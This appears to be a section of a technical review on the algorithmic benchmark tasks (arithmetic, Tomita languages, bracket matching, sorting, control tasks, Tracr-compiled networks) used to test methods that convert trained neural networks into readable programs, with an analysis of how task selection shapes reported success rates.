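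Arithmetic on bits or digits tests whether a network can pass information from one digit to the next. In binary division by 3, the input 1000011 (67) should give 0010110 (22, ignoring the remainder). The digits arrive from the left, as in long division on paper, so the network only has to remember the remainder so far, which is 0, 1 or 2. In addition, which is tested in bases from 2 to 7, the network has to remember the carry.

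Running sums and delays test storage. If the task is to add the last two numbers at each step, the list 4, 7, 1, 9 becomes 4, 11, 8, 10. With a delay of two steps, it becomes 0, 0, 4, 7. A running total fits in a single number however long the list is, but a delay requires storing every number not yet output.

Modular counting requires a network to keep only the remainder of a running total. For example, the running sum modulo 3 turns the inputs 2, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 2. Parity is the same task modulo 2.

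The physics tasks turn a list of pushes into a list of positions, so the network has to keep running totals of velocity and position. In the gravity task, each step subtracts 1 from the push, adds the result to the velocity and then adds the velocity to the position. Pushes of 3, 1 and 0 give the positions 2, 4 and 5. A magnetic version has two dimensions, and the velocity in each one affects the force in the other.

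Some tasks, such as detecting perfect squares or palindromes, fit none of these families. Another is dithering, which turns shades of grey into black and white while keeping the total brightness as close as possible to the original. If white has brightness 15, four pixels of brightness 5 become black, white, black, black.

The memory the networks needed ranged from a single hidden value, which was enough for 16 of the 62 tasks, to 81 for the most demanding task.

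### Regular languages and brackets

Regular languages test whether a network can keep track of a fixed number of situations. The best-known examples are the seven Tomita languages, named after the computer scientist Masaru Tomita. The last column counts the states in the smallest automaton, including a state for strings that are already beyond rescue:

| Language | Rule | Accepted | Rejected | States |
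|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | only 1s | 111 | 110 | 2 |
| Tomita 2 | 10 repeated | 1010 | 1001 | 3 |
| Tomita 3 | no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 0110 | 0101 | 5 |
| Tomita 4 | no 000 | 1001 | 1000 | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | even length and an even number of 1s | 0110 | 0111 | 4 |
| Tomita 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 000 | 001 | 3 |
| Tomita 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 0110 | 1010 | 5 |

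None of these languages needs an automaton with more than five states, so they can show whether a method works at all but reveal little about how far it scales. Huang and colleagues use all seven and add ten more regular languages, such as strings of a's whose length is a multiple of four. Jiang and colleagues also include languages that no finite automaton recognises, such as strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order, which include aabbcc but not aabbc.

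A finite automaton can check whether brackets match if the nesting depth is limited. If at most two brackets may be open at once, (()) is valid and ((())) is not, and the automaton needs only one state for each depth and one for errors. Without a limit, the network has to count how many brackets are open. With two kinds of bracket, it has to remember which kinds are open and in what order. Counting each kind separately would accept ([)], even though its brackets close in the wrong order.

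In the MIPS version, the network reports at every step whether the string so far is balanced, so "(())" gives 0, 0, 0, 1. The strings have at most 20 symbols, so no balanced string can be more than 10 brackets deep. A task with unlimited depth tests unlimited counting only if the test strings keep getting longer.

### Copying, sorting and counting

Transformers can look back at the whole input, so many of their tests require them to find or compare symbols that are far apart. Huang and colleagues use 11 tasks of this general kind, with training inputs of up to 50 symbols and test inputs of up to 150:

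- Sorting turns 14, 23, 6, 9 into 6, 9, 14, 23, which requires comparing each number with the others.
- Copying turns 14, 23, 6, 9 into the same list again, which tests whether the network can keep its place.
- Counting turns 14, 19 into 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19. The network has to know where to start and when to stop.
- Finding the most frequent symbol turns "abacab" into "a", which requires a tally.

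Small choices in how the inputs are built can change what a task tests. The version of copying with repeated symbols uses only two symbols. With a large alphabet, most short runs of symbols would occur only once, and the network could find its place by matching the last few symbols. For parity, Huang and colleagues spread the number of 1s evenly over all possible values. With 50 random bits, the network would rarely see a count below 15 or above 35.

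Tasks with the same name can also differ. When the MIPS networks add two binary numbers, they receive both bits of each column together, so they only have to keep track of the carry. The transformers in "Decompiling ordinarily trained transformers" read both numbers in full before writing the sum, so they also have to work out which digits belong together. For parity, the MIPS network gives an answer after every bit, whereas the transformers give one answer at the end. MIPS recovered programs for both tasks and the method for transformers recovered neither, but these results don't contradict each other because the tasks differ.

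### Hidden functions, control and games

A hidden function is a short program whose code the method has no access to. One example is FizzBuzz, a common programming exercise, which replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz", and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz", and leaves other numbers unchanged. Such functions test whether a method can find the conditions that separate one kind of output from another. In most of the experiments in "Programs written by a language model", a hidden function replaces the network.

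In control tasks, the input is a set of sensor readings and the output is an action. For example, a pendulum that is falling to the right should get a push to the left, but pushes of many different sizes would keep it upright. Games such as Breakout are similar, with a board as the input and a move as the output. These tasks test how well a program responds to situations that its own actions have created. There is usually no single right program, so researchers judge each program by a lap time, a score or the number of unsafe runs.

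The table compares the families:

| Family | Input | Memory needed | Network | Language of the program | Right algorithm known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit and digit arithmetic | bits or digits | a carry or remainder | recurrent, transformer | Python | yes |
| Running sums and delays | whole numbers | a total or the last few numbers | recurrent, Discrete Transformer | Python | yes |
| Modular counting | bits or whole numbers | a remainder | recurrent, transformer | automaton, Python | yes |
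| Simple physics | pushes | position and velocity | recurrent, Discrete Transformer | Python | yes |
| Regular languages | strings | a fixed number of states | recurrent, transformer | automaton, C-RASP, D-RASP | yes |
| Brackets, limited depth | strings | the current depth | transformer | C-RASP, D-RASP | yes |
| Brackets, any depth | strings | a count, or the order of open brackets | recurrent, transformer | automaton, C-RASP, Python | yes |
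| Copying, sorting, most frequent symbol | lists of symbols | the whole list | transformer | D-RASP, Python | yes |
| Hidden functions | numbers, words or lists | none between inputs | usually none | Python | yes |
| Control and games | sensor readings or a board | at most a few recent readings | neural controller | small controller language, Python | no, only a score |

The C-RASP programs come from searches on labelled strings, without a network.

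### Why researchers choose algorithmic tasks

Most of these task families have three practical advantages. A computer can generate unlimited new inputs, so researchers never have to reuse test data. The outputs are exact, so researchers can count matches without choosing a tolerance. They also know an algorithm that solves the task, which helps them recognise it in the extracted code and write difficult test cases. When an extracted program gives a wrong answer, they can check whether the network made the same mistake.

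Good inputs are hard to generate. Only 1.6% of 20-character strings made from one kind of bracket are balanced. A network that only checked whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal would still classify 84% of random strings correctly, because most invalid strings also fail this check. Huang and colleagues tried a method that Butoi and colleagues published in 2025, which alters valid strings to make harder invalid ones. It helped, but networks still learned shortcuts on brackets with limited nesting depth.

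The network was trained to name every symbol that could come next in a valid string, which removed the need for invalid strings. For example, if the language consists of even-length strings of a's, only another "a" can follow "a", but after "aa" the string can either continue or end.

Familiar algorithms also have a disadvantage when a language model writes the program, because the model may recognise the task from a few examples. Tey and Jiang used neutral labels for their hidden functions, but such labels would do little to stop a model from recognising binary addition.

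### What each success rate measures

MIPS solved 32 of its 62 tasks, or 52% (see "Turning a recurrent network's hidden states into Python"). Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that their recurrent networks did not learn perfectly, and they do not report how many there were. The 52% is therefore the success rate only for tasks that a network had learned perfectly. If they had discarded 40 tasks, MIPS would have produced a correct program for only 32 of the original 102, or 31%. The filter makes sense for their question, which was whether learned algorithms can be extracted, but it means the success rate does not account for failures in training.

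The success rate also depends on how many versions of each task the list contains. Six tasks add up the last two to seven numbers, and six more return the current number or one from up to five steps earlier. MIPS solved all 12 of these, but only 2 of another 12, made up of six tasks on addition in different bases and six on running sums modulo 3 to 8. Adding tasks that sum the last eight to 20 numbers would probably raise the success rate without any improvement in the method.

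Michaud and colleagues deliberately included tasks that involve majorities, minimums, maximums and absolute values. They expected their networks to learn these functions more easily than other non-linear ones, because the networks use units that turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. MIPS solved only 2 of these 8 tasks, so a function that a network learns perfectly can still be hard to extract.

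Zhang and colleagues tested the Discrete Transformer on 24 whole-number tasks, 22 of which are on the published MIPS list. They say that they left out tasks whose rules PySR's usual operators cannot express, such as detecting palindromes. This changes the comparison considerably:

| Part of the MIPS list | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by Zhang and colleagues | 22 | 19 | 86% |
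| Left out | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Whole list | 62 | 32 | 52% |

"Training transformers that can be converted into code" reports that the Discrete Transformer succeeded on 20 of 24 tasks, but the rules of these tasks mostly suit its formula language. The comparison with MIPS includes only 3 of the 30 tasks on which MIPS failed, so it can't show which system would do better on the other 27.

The stated rule does not explain every choice. The task of adding the last three numbers is missing, although it requires only addition. The running sum modulo 3 is included, even though PySR's basic operators do not include remainders. The published program for it uses two fractions that happen to give the right answer when the previous result and the new number add up to 4 or less, which is always true if the numbers are all 0, 1 or 2. The program does not compute remainders in general. For a sum of 5, it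 would output about 1.3 instead of 2.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two tasks that did not fit their usual attention patterns: looking up a value by its key and averaging all the numbers so far. They had to add a new pattern for the lookup and allow ordinary averaging attention for the other task, but the extracted programs were then accurate. The method may also work on some of the missing tasks, but it would need similar extensions.

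In the decompilation study, Huang and colleagues succeeded on 17 of 28 tasks, using the network that generalised best out of 108 for each task. This is therefore the method's success rate on the most promising networks they could find. The perfect score on eight algorithmic tasks is even more limited, because it covers only tasks on which at least one network generalised.

Neither figure measures the chance of success with a network someone already has. The experiment with ten random seeds comes closer, since nobody selected the seeds by their results. Across the same eight tasks, the method decompiled 56 of 80 networks, or 70%. This figure still excludes the tasks on which no network generalised.

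The C-RASP search has a similar restriction. Jiang and colleagues perfectly fitted 13 of the 18 languages that C-RASP can express, or 13 of 22 if the four it cannot express are included. The second rate reflects the limits of C-RASP as well as the performance of the search.

Choosing tasks at random is one way to avoid favouring a method. Weiss and colleagues set the number of states and symbols in their automata and generated the rules at random.

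### Networks compiled from known programs

Researchers may know an algorithm for a task without knowing which one a trained network uses. Compiling a RASP program with Tracr gives them a network whose algorithm they do know. If the program stores the previous symbol at each position and then uses it to find a match, a method for recovering the mechanism should find both steps. A recovered program that produces the same outputs without storing the previous symbol may have 100% fidelity, but it describes the wrong mechanism.

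A compiler can also generate as many pairs of weights and programs as a researcher needs, which is useful for training a second network to translate weights into programs.

Compiled networks are probably easier to describe than trained ones, because their weights follow the structure of the program. Each variable can have its own place in the residual stream, and the network needs no components that the program does not use. One averaging head is enough to find the most frequent letter, but the trained four-layer network for this task had 16 heads. The Breakout network that a language model wrote also used far fewer of its weights than a trained one. Tests on compiled networks alone would therefore barely measure how well a method separates overlapping variables or discards redundant parts.

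People also write the programs, and they tend to write tidy ones. One of the networks that Lee and colleagues trained to count relied on the sum of all the counts. Few people would write a program that works this way, so a collection of compiled networks is unlikely to contain anything like it. Researchers could compile random programs instead, but these might be odd in different ways from the programs that training finds.

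### What the tasks leave out

Almost all of these tasks have clean, unambiguous inputs. A network that reads handwriting, by contrast, may have to classify a stroke that could be a 1 or a 7. People may disagree about the answer, so there may be no correct output to compare with, and a tiny change to the image could change the network's classification. The exceptions include control experiments that add sensor noise and a study in which Tey and Jiang asked a language model for judgements about houses.

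Each network also usually learns only one task. A network that can both sort and copy has to select which to do, and it may use the same heads for both. The closest the decompilation study comes to a network with several tasks is one that finds the most frequent bit in each of three interleaved bit strings, but this network applies the same rule three times. Hayes and colleagues studied attention heads from language models with many abilities, but each program describes one head's attention pattern, not how the heads work together on a task.

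Some behaviour has no short description. To match a network that correctly names the capital of every country, a program would need a list of nearly 200 pairs. A search for short programs would fail, even though the list is easy to read and check. Choosing tasks with simple rules excludes most such cases, but a network can still learn something more complicated than its task, as Weiss and colleagues' email-address network did.
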